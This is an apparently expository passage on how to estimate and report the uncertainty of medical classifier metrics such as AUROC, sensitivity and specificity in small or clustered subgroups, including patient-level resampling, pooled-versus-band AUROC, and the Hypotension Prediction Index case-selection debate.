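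Bias is the average gap between the estimated and true values. AUROC's bias shrank as the number of events grew and was effectively zero from about 1,837 events, whatever the event rate. Even at the lowest rate, one event for every 217 visits without one, AUROC was reliable in the largest dataset, which had 4,591 events. The errors in sensitivity depended on the number of events, and those in specificity on the number of non-events. Positive predictive value and accuracy also depended on the event rate, even in large datasets.

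Coverage improved in the same way. The usual interval for a cross-validated AUROC relies on a standard-error formula that is accurate only in large samples. The interval's coverage was too low with few events and reached about 95% by 1,837 events. Minus and colleagues also calculated intervals from the actual spread of the 2,500 results, and for AUROC these had close to 95% coverage at every size. Coverage was therefore low at small sizes mainly because the formula misjudged the standard error. A researcher with a single dataset can't observe that spread and has to rely on a formula or on resampling.

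The figure of 1,837 events, which corresponds to 100,000 visits at the highest event rate, is imprecise. The next smaller number of events in the simulation was about 918, so the bias could have disappeared anywhere between the two. The journal version of *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* instead describes near-zero bias with 1,000 events.

It is also not a minimum for testing a finished classifier. The simulation had to use the same events for both training and testing. With 23 events, the fewest simulated, ordinary logistic regression on 149 variables had a true AUROC of only 0.53, while ridge regression, which keeps the weights on the variables small, reached 0.82. This training problem doesn't arise when developers test a finished classifier on new patients. The AUROC estimate is then right on average even with five positive cases, but any one estimate may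 be far off. For a band with 100 positive cases, the main concern is the standard error of about 0.03, not bias.

### Which interval to use when cases are few

André and colleagues compared confidence interval methods on real classifiers. They took 19 models for each of 12 medical image classification tasks and fitted a smooth curve to each model's outputs. Treating that curve as the truth, they drew up to 10,000 samples at each of several sizes and counted how often each method's interval contained the true value. They did the same for 12 tasks in which models outline organs or tumors.

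One method, the bootstrap, draws new samples of the same size from the test data, with replacement, and recalculates the measure each time. The percentile bootstrap takes the middle 95% of the recalculated values as the interval. The table shows the intervals four methods give for a small test, along with the coverage André and colleagues found for accuracy with 10 cases. Accuracy is a proportion, so their result should also apply roughly to sensitivity measured on 10 positive cases.

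| Method | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Coverage with 10 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.55–1.05 | 1.00–1.00 | Poor |
| Wilson | 0.49–0.94 | 0.72–1.00 | About 95% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.44–0.97 | 0.69–1.00 | Above 95% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.50–1.00 | 1.00–1.00 | 91% |

Intervals from BCa, a version of the bootstrap that corrects for bias and skew, contained the true value only 88% of the time. BCa is the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library, so many researchers use it without choosing it. Wilson's advantage over the bootstrap was meaningful only below about 25 cases. Even a method with the right coverage gives wide intervals when the sample is small. With 10 cases, the typical interval for a classification measure was about 0.5 wide.

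For AUROC, André and colleagues tested only bootstrap intervals. Typical coverage reached 92.5% with about 25 cases, but the intervals were still more than 0.05 wide with 1,000. These totals include all classes, and the rarest class had far fewer cases. Most of the failures came from datasets in which some classes were much smaller than others. With 50 cases and the percentile bootstrap, such datasets accounted for every serious failure for accuracy and 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each class.

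A rare class can also make the bootstrap fail. If a band has 1,000 patients and three positive cases, about one resample in 20 contains no positive case, and AUROC is then undefined. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a free toolbox for testing medical imaging models by subgroup, resamples the positive and negative cases separately when there are few of them, so that every resample contains both. Bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow when a proportion measured on few cases is close to 1. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding pseudo-counts, imaginary cases that keep the resamples from all being perfect.

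The meval toolbox uses Wilson intervals for sensitivity and specificity. For AUROC it normally uses DeLong's method, which estimates the standard error from how much the shares described earlier vary between cases. It uses a method by Newcombe instead for groups of 50 or fewer samples and for any group with an AUROC of 1.00, because DeLong's intervals have very poor coverage in both situations.

Sutariya and Petersen describe the limit of 50 as a number of samples, not positive cases, so it would miss many bands with too few positive cases. A band with 1,000 negative cases and 5 positive ones is well above the limit and would get a DeLong interval, even though the standard error depends mostly on the 5 positive cases. For rare classes, a limit on the size of the smaller class would make more sense.

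In one of their own tests, Sutariya and Petersen did control the number of positive cases. They built a chest X-ray test set by drawing 35 images with each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups, or fewer when they couldn't find 35. The model's average AUROC was 0.79. By the simple formula, 35 positive cases give a standard error of about 0.05 at that AUROC, so the interval for a single group would extend about 0.09 either way.

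### Perfect separation

When a classifier separates the two classes perfectly, its AUROC is 1.00, and the share of negative cases scoring lower is 1 for every positive case. Because these shares don't vary, DeLong's method estimates a standard error of zero and an interval from 1.00 to 1.00. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample of perfectly separated cases is also perfectly separated. André and colleagues call such single-point intervals misleading, since they leave out the uncertainty about patients who weren't in the sample. A classifier with an AUROC of 1.00 on three patients would appear more certain than one with 0.97 on 3,000 patients.

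Newcombe's method avoids this in much the same way as Wilson's, by calculating the standard error from each possible true AUROC instead of the measured one. Applying the idea to the simple formula shows the effect. The lower limit is the value of A at which a measured AUROC of 1.00 would be exactly 1.96 standard errors away:

1 − A = 1.96 × √(A²(1 − A) / ((1 + A) × P)).

Squaring both sides and canceling 1 − A gives 1 − A² = 3.84 × A²/P, so A = √(P/(P + 3.84)). This is the square root of Wilson's lower limit for a perfect sensitivity. A is 0.75 with 5 positive cases, 0.85 with 10, and 0.96 with 50. Newcombe uses a somewhat different variance formula, so his limits differ too. Any such limit is rough with five cases, but it is far more useful than an interval of zero width.

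### Intervals in published subgroup tests

Published tests of small subgroups have intervals as wide as the formulas predict. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested two models that detect aortic stenosis (a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart) from ultrasound scans. The dataset has 599 labeled scans, 505 of them from White patients, and three predefined test sets of about 120 scans each. Each test set contains three to eight scans from each of the smaller racial and ethnic groups.

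For the model trained on this dataset, the 95% interval for balanced accuracy was 63% to 84% for White patients, 33% to 100% for both Asian and Latino patients, and 0% to 100% for Black patients. The AUROC intervals for all three smaller groups covered the full range of possible values, from 0.00 to 1.00.

The other model had been trained on a different hospital's scans. Its AUROC for Latino patients was 1.00 on the first two test sets and 0.00 on the third, which had three Latino scans. Three scans that include both healthy and diseased hearts make only two pairs of one healthy and one diseased heart, so the AUROC can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Feeney and colleagues describe their subgroup analysis as exploratory and conclude that there isn't enough evidence that either model works for these groups.

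Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew a more confident conclusion from similarly small groups in *Predictive factors for mortality in acute mesenteric ischemia*. Acute mesenteric ischemia is a sudden loss of blood supply to the intestine. The researchers used data from 235 patients, 44 of whom died, to build a model that predicts death in hospital from age, heart failure and two blood tests. They then tested it within subgroups of the same patients.

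The heart failure subgroup had 17 patients, of whom 11 died and 6 survived. Specificity was 1.00 (interval 0.54 to 1.00) and sensitivity was 0.82 (interval 0.48 to 0.98). These limits match the exact method. Wilson's method would give 0.61 to 1.00 for specificity, which is narrower but still consistent with the model wrongly flagging more than a third of survivors. Chen and colleagues conclude that performance was stable across subgroups, because AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 and none of the differences was significant. With six survivors, though, a large drop in specificity could easily go unnoticed.

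Their results also provide a check on the simple formula. Among patients under 65, 6 died and 87 survived, and the researchers report an AUROC of 0.782 with an interval of 0.54 to 1.00. Putting 0.782 and 6 positive cases into the formula gives a standard error of 0.11 and an interval of 0.56 to 1.00. When researchers leave out the interval, readers can therefore estimate it from the AUROC and the number of positive cases, provided the cases are separate patients.

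## Many recordings from few patients

Sensitivity and AUROC are calculated as if every positive case came from a different patient. In the pulse-sensor benchmark, the positive cases are 30-second segments, and one patient can supply hundreds. Multifocal atrial tachycardia, a fast, irregular rhythm that starts at several points in the upper chambers, has 1,725 segments, more than ventricular tachycardia. But they come from only 16 patients, so the two test folds probably include about three patients with the rhythm. It still passed the cut-off of 1,000 segments that Moulaeifard and colleagues set for a separate score, while junctional tachycardia, also from 16 patients, fell short with 571. If the cut-off had been a minimum number of patients, both rhythms would have been treated the same way.

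### Why segments from one patient are alike

The shape of a pulse wave depends on the patient's arteries, the fit of the sensor and the drugs in the blood, none of which changes much in half a minute. If a network misclassifies one segment, it will probably misclassify the next. Segments can also share label errors, because one wrong rhythm note can mislabel up to 30 of them. The average patient with ventricular tachycardia has 24 segments, or 12 minutes of signal, so a single note could cover them all.

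Copying every recording ten times would add no information, but the formulas would give a standard error about three times smaller. Segments from one patient aren't exact copies, so they add some information, though less than the same number of segments from different patients.

Putting each patient in only one fold removes a bias from the estimate, but the test segments are still grouped by patient, and the standard error has to account for that. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026), a study of breast scans, therefore splits the data by patient to control bias and separately resamples by patient to measure uncertainty.

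### Within-patient correlation and the design effect

The within-patient correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results from one patient are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between patients. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of segments from half the patients and 50% from the other half, for an average of 70%. The variance between patients is 0.20², or 0.04. The total variance of a single detected-or-missed result is 0.70 × 0.30, or 0.21, so ρ is 0.19. It would be 0 if every patient had the same detection rate, and 1 if the classifier detected either all or none of each patient's segments.

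Now take m segments from each patient, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum is m × σ² plus m(m − 1) × ρσ², because each segment is correlated with the m − 1 others. Dividing by the value for unrelated segments, m × σ², gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of segments divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the related segments in the dataset. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

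One patient counts for at most 1/ρ independent cases, however long the recording. When ρ is 0.5, that limit is two. New patients therefore add more than longer recordings do. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* gives an example with 400 texts, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a ρ of 0.1. The 95% interval for sensitivity is ±0.043 with 10 texts per person and ±0.093 with 50.

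The design effect is derived for averages, but *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) showed that a similar formula works approximately for rank-based statistics if ρ is replaced with a correlation between ranks. AUROC is a rank-based statistic.

Unequal numbers of segments per patient make the loss larger, because the patients with the most segments dominate the result. In the formula, the average m is then replaced by the sum of the squared segment counts divided by the total number of segments. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* calls the plain average a reasonable approximation, which is true when the counts are fairly similar.

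### Estimating the sample for ventricular tachycardia

The test folds should hold about 11 of the 53 patients with ventricular tachycardia and 255 of their 1,273 segments. With 24 segments per patient and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.5, or 12.5, so the 255 segments carry about as much information as 20 independent cases.

However, the number of segments per patient probably varies widely. If the 16 patients in the first release still account for 1,146 of the segments, they average about 72 each, and the other 37 patients have three or four each. The adjusted m is then about 65 instead of 24, and the 255 segments are equivalent to about 8 independent cases.

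| ρ | Effective sample size, equal numbers per patient | Effective sample size, unequal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 32 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 4 |

Moulaeifard and colleagues don't report enough to calculate ρ, so 0.5 is an assumption. That value is plausible for a rhythm that many patients have only once, for a few minutes.

The estimates for blood-pressure bands are less certain, because the benchmark doesn't give patient counts by band. Probably about four test patients have pressure recordings, which would give about 100 segments in total. Two of the five bands have no result for this rhythm, so each of the other three would have about 33 segments, from perhaps two patients.

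At the rhythm's overall AUROC of 0.75, the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.05 if the 33 segments are treated as separate cases, and 0.20 if only the two patients are counted. With the segment count, the AUROC of 0.92 at low pressure is more than three standard errors above 0.75, and the 0.42 in stage 2 hypertension is nearly seven below. With the patient count, both are within two standard errors. The formula is crude for two patients, but counting segments makes the differences look far more certain than they are.

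Results for demographic groups have the same problem. The AUROC for ventricular tachycardia was 0.84 in White patients, 0.79 in Hispanic patients, 0.74 in Asian patients and 0.39 in Black patients. Eleven patients split among these groups would leave one or two in most of them, so the 0.39 may come from a single person. Atrial fibrillation had about 226 patients in the test folds, so its overall AUROC of 0.96 is much safer to interpret. Its standard error is about 0.01 even when each patient counts only once.

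### How much wider the intervals become

Some recent studies have calculated intervals both ways on the same data. The clearest examples use motion sensors to classify activities such as walking and sitting. They cut each person's signal into many short windows, as is done with a pulse recording.

Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, used phone recordings from 25 people to test whether a classifier's macro-F1 exceeded a target of 0.755. Macro-F1 is the average across activities of a score combining precision and sensitivity. The classifier scored 0.774, which was significantly above the target when they treated every window of recording as independent (standard error 0.004, p < 0.001), but not when they treated each person as the independent unit (standard error 0.020, p = 0.18).

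Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, compared two classifiers on two datasets and gave intervals for the difference in accuracy. The ratios below follow from their figures.

| Data | People | Measure | Width of 95% interval, by window | Width, by person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (Hong and colleagues) | 25 | Macro-F1 | 0.017 | 0.080 | 4.7 |
| Phone (Shi and colleagues) | 51 | Accuracy difference | 0.007 | 0.049 | 6.5 |
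| Thigh sensor (Shi and colleagues) | 22 | Accuracy difference | 0.005 | 0.092 | 18 |

Even a small correlation can have this effect when each person supplies many windows. Hong and colleagues had roughly 370 windows per person, so a ratio of 4.7 implies a ρ of only about 0.06. For ventricular tachycardia, the estimates at a ρ of 0.5 imply intervals 3.5 times as wide if patients contribute equal numbers of segments and 5.7 times as wide if they contribute unequal numbers. The ratios measured on movement data may not carry over to heart rhythm, but the method is not specific to motion sensors.

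The correlation can also fade with time. Hong and colleagues simulated data with 100 to 300 observations from each person. Intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true sensitivity in only 20–33% of samples when all of a person's observations were equally correlated, and in 74–89% when the correlation faded as observations grew further apart. Their coverage was as poor with 200 people as with 50. Intervals based on people rather than single observations reached 92–95%. Segments spread over several days therefore give more information than the same number from one hour if the patient's signal changes in between. But a trait such as stiff arteries links all of a patient's segments, however far apart they are.

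Correcting only for the similarity of neighboring windows is not enough. Shi and colleagues simulated two equally accurate classifiers and tested for a difference between them at the 5% level. When the claim was about new people, a test that treated windows as independent found a false difference 72% of the time. Allowing for correlation over time within each recording lowered this rate only to 66%, while a test comparing people had a rate of 5.5%.

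Despite these results, papers differ in whether they resample segments or people. *Holter-to-Sleep* (2026), which analyzes sleep from a heart recording, calculates its intervals by resampling 30-second segments. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a study of atrial fibrillation and pulse sensors, does the same but warns that its intervals don't describe variation between people. *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance* (2026), which covers brain and heart recordings, resamples people.

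### Resampling whole patients

The cluster bootstrap randomly draws patients, whereas the ordinary bootstrap draws segments. Each resample draws as many patients as the original data contains, with replacement, and includes all of a patient's segments each time that patient is drawn. The method needs no estimate of ρ and allows for patients having different numbers of segments.

Resampling by patient requires enough patients. If a band has two positive patients, drawing positive and negative patients separately keeps the AUROC defined in every resample, but each resample can contain only the first positive patient twice, the second twice, or one of each. The interval can therefore hardly extend beyond the two patients' own AUROCs. If each of these is equally likely to fall above or below the true value, both fall on the same side half the time, and the interval then misses the true value,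 so its coverage is at most about 50%. With four positive patients, the same argument gives a limit of 88%.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* measured the coverage of confidence intervals in simulations with a true value of 0.90, a ρ of about 0.1 and about 30 texts per person. Intervals that ignored which texts came from the same person contained the true value about 65% of the time. Cluster bootstrap intervals contained it more often, but less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 20 people.

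The hierarchical bootstrap resamples people and then resamples each person's texts, which gives wider intervals than the cluster bootstrap. With 20 people and added pseudo-counts, the hierarchical bootstrap had 95% coverage and the cluster bootstrap had 92%. When each person had only about three texts, the hierarchical intervals were wider than necessary.

For sensitivity, the same simulations support a Wilson interval that uses the effective sample size, reduced further to account for the number of patients. The reduction multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t comes from Student's t distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than the number of patients. This factor is 0.77 for 11 patients, 0.38 for four and 0.02 for two.

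The deep network detected 60% of the ventricular tachycardia segments in the test folds. Counting all 255 segments as independent gives an interval of 54% to 66%. With a ρ of 0.5 and 11 patients, the adjusted interval is 36% to 80% if each patient contributed the same number of segments, and 25% to 87% if the numbers are as unequal as they seem to be.

### Obuchowski's variance for clustered AUROC

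In 1997, the statistician Nancy Obuchowski extended DeLong's method to patients who supply several test results. Her version uses the same shares of outscored cases, but adds up each patient's deviations from the overall AUROC before squaring. Suppose a patient has five positive segments whose shares are all 0.2 below the overall AUROC. Squaring each deviation and then adding gives 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. Adding first gives −1.0, and squaring that gives 1.0, which is five times as much. The estimated variance is therefore larger when a patient's segments deviate in the same direction.

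With M positive and N negative segments, the variance is

S₁₀/M + S₀₁/N + 2 × S₁₁/(M × N).

S₁₀ measures how much the totals for positive segments vary between patients, and S₀₁ does the same for negative segments. S₁₁ measures whether patients whose positive segments score unusually well also have negative segments that score well. S₁₁ matters for heart rhythms because a patient with ventricular tachycardia usually also has hours of another rhythm.

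The Cleveland Clinic's guide, *ROC analysis of clustered data with R*, applies the method to a doctor's ratings of 65 arteries in 36 patients. The AUROC was 0.984, with a standard error of 0.011 and a 95% interval of 0.963 to 1.005. The upper limit exceeds 1, the highest possible AUROC, because the interval is symmetrical around the estimate, like the Wald interval for a proportion.

The method is unreliable when few patients are positive. With one positive patient, the calculation of S₁₀ divides by zero. With two, their deviations from the average are equal and opposite, so the estimate of variation between positive patients depends on a single number. If the model separates the classes perfectly, the estimated variance is zero, as it is with DeLong's original method. Konietschke and Brunner (2009) found that the test statistic of a related method for comparing several readers can become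 negative in small samples.

### Segment, episode or patient

Researchers can also avoid the problem by giving each patient one result, such as the share of segments detected or whether the classifier raised an alarm during the arrhythmia. Patients are independent, so the ordinary Wilson interval applies to a yes-or-no result. If the classifier detects all four positive patients in a band, the interval is wide, from 0.51 to 1.00, but it requires no assumption about ρ.

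The choice of unit also changes the estimate itself. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of 200 segments from one patient and 40% of 10 segments from each of four others. Sensitivity is 0.86 by segment but 0.51 when each patient counts equally. The first figure measures how much of the arrhythmia the classifier detects, and the second measures how well it works for a typical patient. Shi and colleagues found a smaller example in the thigh-sensor data. One of their two classifiers was more accurate by 0.07 percentage points when each window or each person counted equally, but the other was more accurate by 2.25 points when each continuous recording counted equally.

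The most useful unit for evaluating an alarm is often the episode, an unbroken run of segments with the rhythm. But if one flagged segment counts as detecting the episode, long episodes are easy to detect by chance. A classifier that flags 5% of segments at random would detect 79% of 15-minute episodes and raise about six false alarms an hour. Episode sensitivity therefore needs to be reported with the false-alarm rate. One patient can also have several episodes, so the confidence interval still has to account for grouping by patient.

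Some questions make sense only for a whole recording. *CARDIOLOGENT* (Oh, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends treatment for arrhythmias found during surgery. Its test data contain 18,873 windows from 65 patients, about 290 each. The paper points out that no single window shows whether an abnormal rhythm happened once or kept returning, although this affects how urgently a patient needs treatment. It scores the system's judgments both by window and by patient.

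### One patient in several bands

Patients can move between bands, so the same patients appear in more than one band and the bands' results are correlated. The variance of the difference between two AUROCs is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.10, the difference has a standard error of 0.14 when the bands share no patients, but 0.06 when shared patients give the two estimates a correlation of 0.8. Treating the bands as independent could hide a real change in performance between them.

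To allow for this, researchers can resample the patients, calculate the AUROC in both bands from that one resample, and record the difference. Repeating this gives an interval for the difference that accounts for the correlation between the bands. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), which looks for lung disease in voice recordings, uses the same approach to compare models tested on the same people. Subtracting one model's interval from another's would have greatly overstated the uncertainty. The method also works for comparing one band with all the test data, since every patient in the band is also in the total.

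If enough patients appear in both bands, researchers can compare each patient with themselves. Suppose five patients have the same arrhythmia at normal and at low blood pressure, and a classifier with a fixed threshold detects these shares of their segments:

| Patient | Normal pressure | Low pressure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.91 | −0.04 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
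| D | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.69 | −0.10 |

Treating the columns as separate groups of five patients gives a 95% interval for the difference of −0.32 to 0.12, while using the five within-patient differences gives −0.17 to −0.03. The second interval is narrower because patients vary a lot in how easy their arrhythmia is to detect, but that variation is mostly the same in both bands, so subtracting removes most of it.

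A paired comparison includes only patients who have the arrhythmia in both bands. It excludes patients whose ventricular tachycardia always occurs with low pressure, and they may be among the sickest. The benchmark's test set has about four patients with ventricular tachycardia and pressure recordings, which is too few for a paired comparison. Atrial fibrillation may have enough, with 1,132 patients in the whole dataset.

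## How a band changes the scores of an unchanged model

In the pulse-sensor benchmark, the AUROC for sinus rhythm is lower in every heart-rate band than overall. Small samples can't explain this, because sinus rhythm is the most common rhythm in the data. The network gives each recording the same score in both calculations, and splitting the data only changes which positive cases the researchers compare with which negative ones.

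### Pooled AUROC as a weighted average

Once researchers divide the data into bands, each positive–negative pair behind the AUROC contains a positive case from some band j and a negative case from some band k. If a is the share of all positive cases that fall in a band and b is the share of all negative cases that do, then pairs of this type make up aⱼ × bₖ of the total. With Aⱼₖ for the chance that a positive case from band j outscores a negative case from band k,

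pooled AUROC = sum over all j and k of aⱼ × bₖ × Aⱼₖ.

When j and k are the same, Aⱼₖ is the ordinary AUROC within that band. The other terms compare cases from different bands, so no band's own AUROC includes them. Three heart-rate bands give nine terms, three of them within-band, and five pressure bands give 25 terms, five of them within-band.

Suppose a model for detecting an arrhythmia is tested on 100 recordings with the arrhythmia and 1,000 without it. The pulse is fast in 90 of the positive recordings and 100 of the negative ones. Within each pulse band, positive and negative scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the positive mean is 0.95 higher, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A fast pulse also adds 1.13 to a recording's score, whether the recording is positive or negative.

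| Positive case from | Negative case from | Share of pairs | Chance that the positive scores higher | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast band | Fast band | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.0675 |
| Slow band | Slow band | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.0675 |
| Fast band | Slow band | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.7533 |
| Slow band | Fast band | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.0045 |
| **All pairs** | | **1.00** | | **0.89** |

The model's AUROC is 0.89 on the pooled data but only 0.75 in each band. Most pooled pairs consist of a positive case with a fast pulse and a negative case with a slow one, and the pulse rate helps to rank those correctly. A score based only on whether the pulse was fast would have a slightly higher pooled AUROC, 0.90, but an AUROC of 0.50 in each band, because all its scores there would be tied.

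If the arrhythmia instead occurred mostly at slow heart rates, with 90% of positive cases and 10% of negative cases in the slow band, the same scores would give a pooled AUROC of 0.51. The AUROC in each band would still be 0.75.

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* that comparisons across groups matter because clinicians usually apply one threshold to everyone. They propose a single figure for each group, calculated from every pair in which at least one case belongs to that group. For a published equation for heart-disease risk, this figure revealed differences between groups that the within-group results had missed. It is less useful with only two bands, because every cross-band pair counts towards both. In the example above it is 0.91 for each band, so a reader would still need the separate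 terms to see where the scores are misaligned.

### Sinus rhythm, sinus tachycardia and sinus arrhythmia

Doctors define normal sinus rhythm partly by a rate of 60 to 100 beats a minute, so nearly all its positive cases should be in the middle band. About 60% of its negative cases are sinus tachycardia or sinus bradycardia, which by definition lie outside that band. Heart rate alone is enough to separate the recordings in about three out of five pairs of one positive and one negative case. The network's AUROC in the middle band is 0.86. If it ranks 98% of the pairs that heart rate can separate correctly, and 86% of the others, the pooled AUROC is 0.93, which matches the reported figure. This check is rough because it places all the other rhythms in the middle band, but it shows that the band figures can be lower than the pooled figure even if the network doesn't perform poorly at any heart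 rate.

A bedside monitor already displays the heart rate, so for a doctor who can read it, the AUROC within a heart-rate band better measures what the network adds. The pooled AUROC measures how well the network sorts recordings on its own.

Moulaeifard and colleagues found that specificity for sinus tachycardia dropped sharply in the band below 60 beats per minute. No true case can exist at that rate, so the recordings labelled positive must result from errors in the labels, the heart rates or their timing, and the results look like a mixture of these errors. At a specificity of 0.80, the network detects 67% of the positive recordings, but to detect 80% it has to flag 87% of the others. About two-thirds of the positive recordings therefore score high, as a fast pulse with a wrong heart rate would, and many of the rest score near the bottom, as a slow pulse with an outdated label would.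 The AUROC of 0.72 in this band probably reflects errors in the records more than the network's performance.

Sinus arrhythmia has the opposite pattern, with an AUROC of 0.61 overall and at least 0.73 in every band. The decomposition shows that this can happen if positive cases in one band score lower than many negative cases in another. The benchmark doesn't include cross-band figures, so this is only one possible explanation. Another involves the roughly 19% of segments with no heart-rate reading, which count towards the pooled AUROC but belong to no band. A few patients with long, badly ranked recordings and no heart rate could alone pull down the pooled figure.

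The results by patient group would fit that second explanation. For sinus arrhythmia, the AUROC is 0.50 in White patients and 0.88 in Black patients, 0.53 in obese patients and 0.91 in overweight patients, and 0.56 in women and 0.78 in men. The test folds contain only about 21 patients with the rhythm, so one or two obese White women with many segments could produce these gaps. Recalculating the overall AUROC on only the segments with a heart-rate reading would help separate the two explanations. If it stayed near 0.61, the cross-band pairs would be responsible.

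### The spectrum effect

A test can also perform differently in two bands because the bands contain different kinds of patients. Researchers who study diagnostic tests call this the spectrum effect. Sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is. If a test detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, its sensitivity is 88% on a ward where 80% of cases are severe and 67% in a clinic where 20% are. Specificity depends on which conditions the patients without the disease have. If the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people and 40% of people with a similar disease, its specificity is 95% among healthy volunteers but 78% in a group where half of the people without the disease have the similar disease.

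Bands of a vital sign tend to sort patients in this way, because low blood pressure and a fast heart are both more common in sicker patients. They also change the mix of negative cases, which may partly explain why the AUROC for atrial fibrillation rises with heart rate. In the fast band, most negative cases are probably sinus tachycardia, which has a very regular pulse. Slow normal rhythms vary more with breathing, so they look more like atrial fibrillation.

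Testing a model on a narrower range of patients can lower its AUROC. In *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction*, Selder, Witteman and colleagues (2026) trained a model for heart patients in Amsterdam to predict an unplanned cardiac admission or death within two years of an outpatient visit. Its AUROC was 0.77 over all 199,961 visits, but between 0.72 and 0.74 in all seven subgroups they list, such as patients with heart failure, those with diabetes and those aged 70 or over.

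Patients with heart failure made 44% of the visits that were followed by an event and 20% of the other visits. Heart-failure status alone would therefore give an AUROC of 0.62, but it is uninformative within the heart-failure group, where everyone has the condition. All seven subgroups consist of older or sicker patients, so testing within any of them removes part of the difference between high-risk and low-risk patients that the model relies on.

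### The Hypotension Prediction Index

Researchers can also change the case mix without meaning to when they choose which recordings to test. Anesthesiologists have argued about this since 2022 in the case of the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial program from Edwards Lifesciences that warns of an imminent fall in blood pressure during surgery. The program combines 23 features of the arterial pressure wave into a number from 0 to 100. Its developers define hypotension as a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. The review *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* (2022) cites the developers' results. Five minutes before an event, they reported a sensitivity and specificity of 92% and an AUROC of 0.97. Fifteen minutes before, sensitivity was 88%, specificity 87% and AUROC 0.95.

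*Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022) traced part of this success to the choice of test data. For positive cases, the developers used the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before a hypotensive event, whatever the pressure at that time. For negative cases, they used the midpoint of a 30-minute stretch in which every reading was above 75 mmHg. A patient at 70 mmHg who soon recovered to 80 was therefore in neither group, although such patients are the most likely to set off false alarms.

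In the resulting data, hypotension followed every reading below 75 mmHg, so a rule based on current pressure alone could flag all those readings without a false alarm. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspected a problem because the published results included a threshold with a specificity of about 100% and a sensitivity above 60%, which they considered implausible for an event that depends on bleeding, drugs and the surgeon's actions. They compare the selection to removing everyone under 60 from the healthy group, so that a model could predict disease in everyone under 60 and always be right.

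In simulated pressures, dropping negative cases below 75 mmHg raised the AUROC of current pressure from 0.75 to 0.93. According to the editorial *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics* (2022), the specificity of a 75 mmHg threshold rose from about 70% to 100%, while its sensitivity stayed at about 70%. The editorial also cites a study of real patients in which the same exclusion raised the AUROC of a simple extrapolation from recent pressures from 0.69 to 0.88.

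The simulated data were not meant to be realistic, and the simulation tested only pressure because the index's formula is a trade secret. Enevoldsen and Vistisen also examined eight later validation studies. Three used the original selection, and three more had the same unusual combination of very high specificity and good sensitivity but did not explain how they chose negative cases. One study avoided the problem by taking readings before non-events as well as before events. Its AUROC was 0.77, but it had only 77 events.

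Dividing the original data at 75 mmHg would have revealed the problem immediately. The lower band contains no negative cases, so specificity and AUROC can't be calculated for it.

Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) replied in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* with an analysis of 2,022 patients from nine earlier studies. Five of the fourteen authors were Edwards employees. The team repeated the original selection, then ran a forward analysis, checking for each of about 4 million readings outside hypotensive events whether hypotension began within the next 5, 10 or 15 minutes.

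| Minutes ahead | Index, original selection | Index, forward analysis | Current pressure alone, forward analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

Davies and colleagues conclude that the index predicts hypotension well, with an AUROC similar to that of the original method. Their figures support this, and the drop from 0.957 to 0.923 is much smaller than in the simulation. However, the original method uses readings from exactly five minutes before an event, while the forward analysis also counts readings closer to it, when the pressure is often already near 65 mmHg and the fall is easier to predict. The drop may therefore understate the effect of the selection.

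In the forward analysis, current pressure alone did at least as well as the index at all three intervals. Pressure also accounted for 77% of the variation in the index. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*, found similar results in 100 surgical patients, with AUROCs of 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for pressure. A pressure alarm at 73 mmHg agreed with the index's default alarm 97% of the time, and they suggest it could replace the index.

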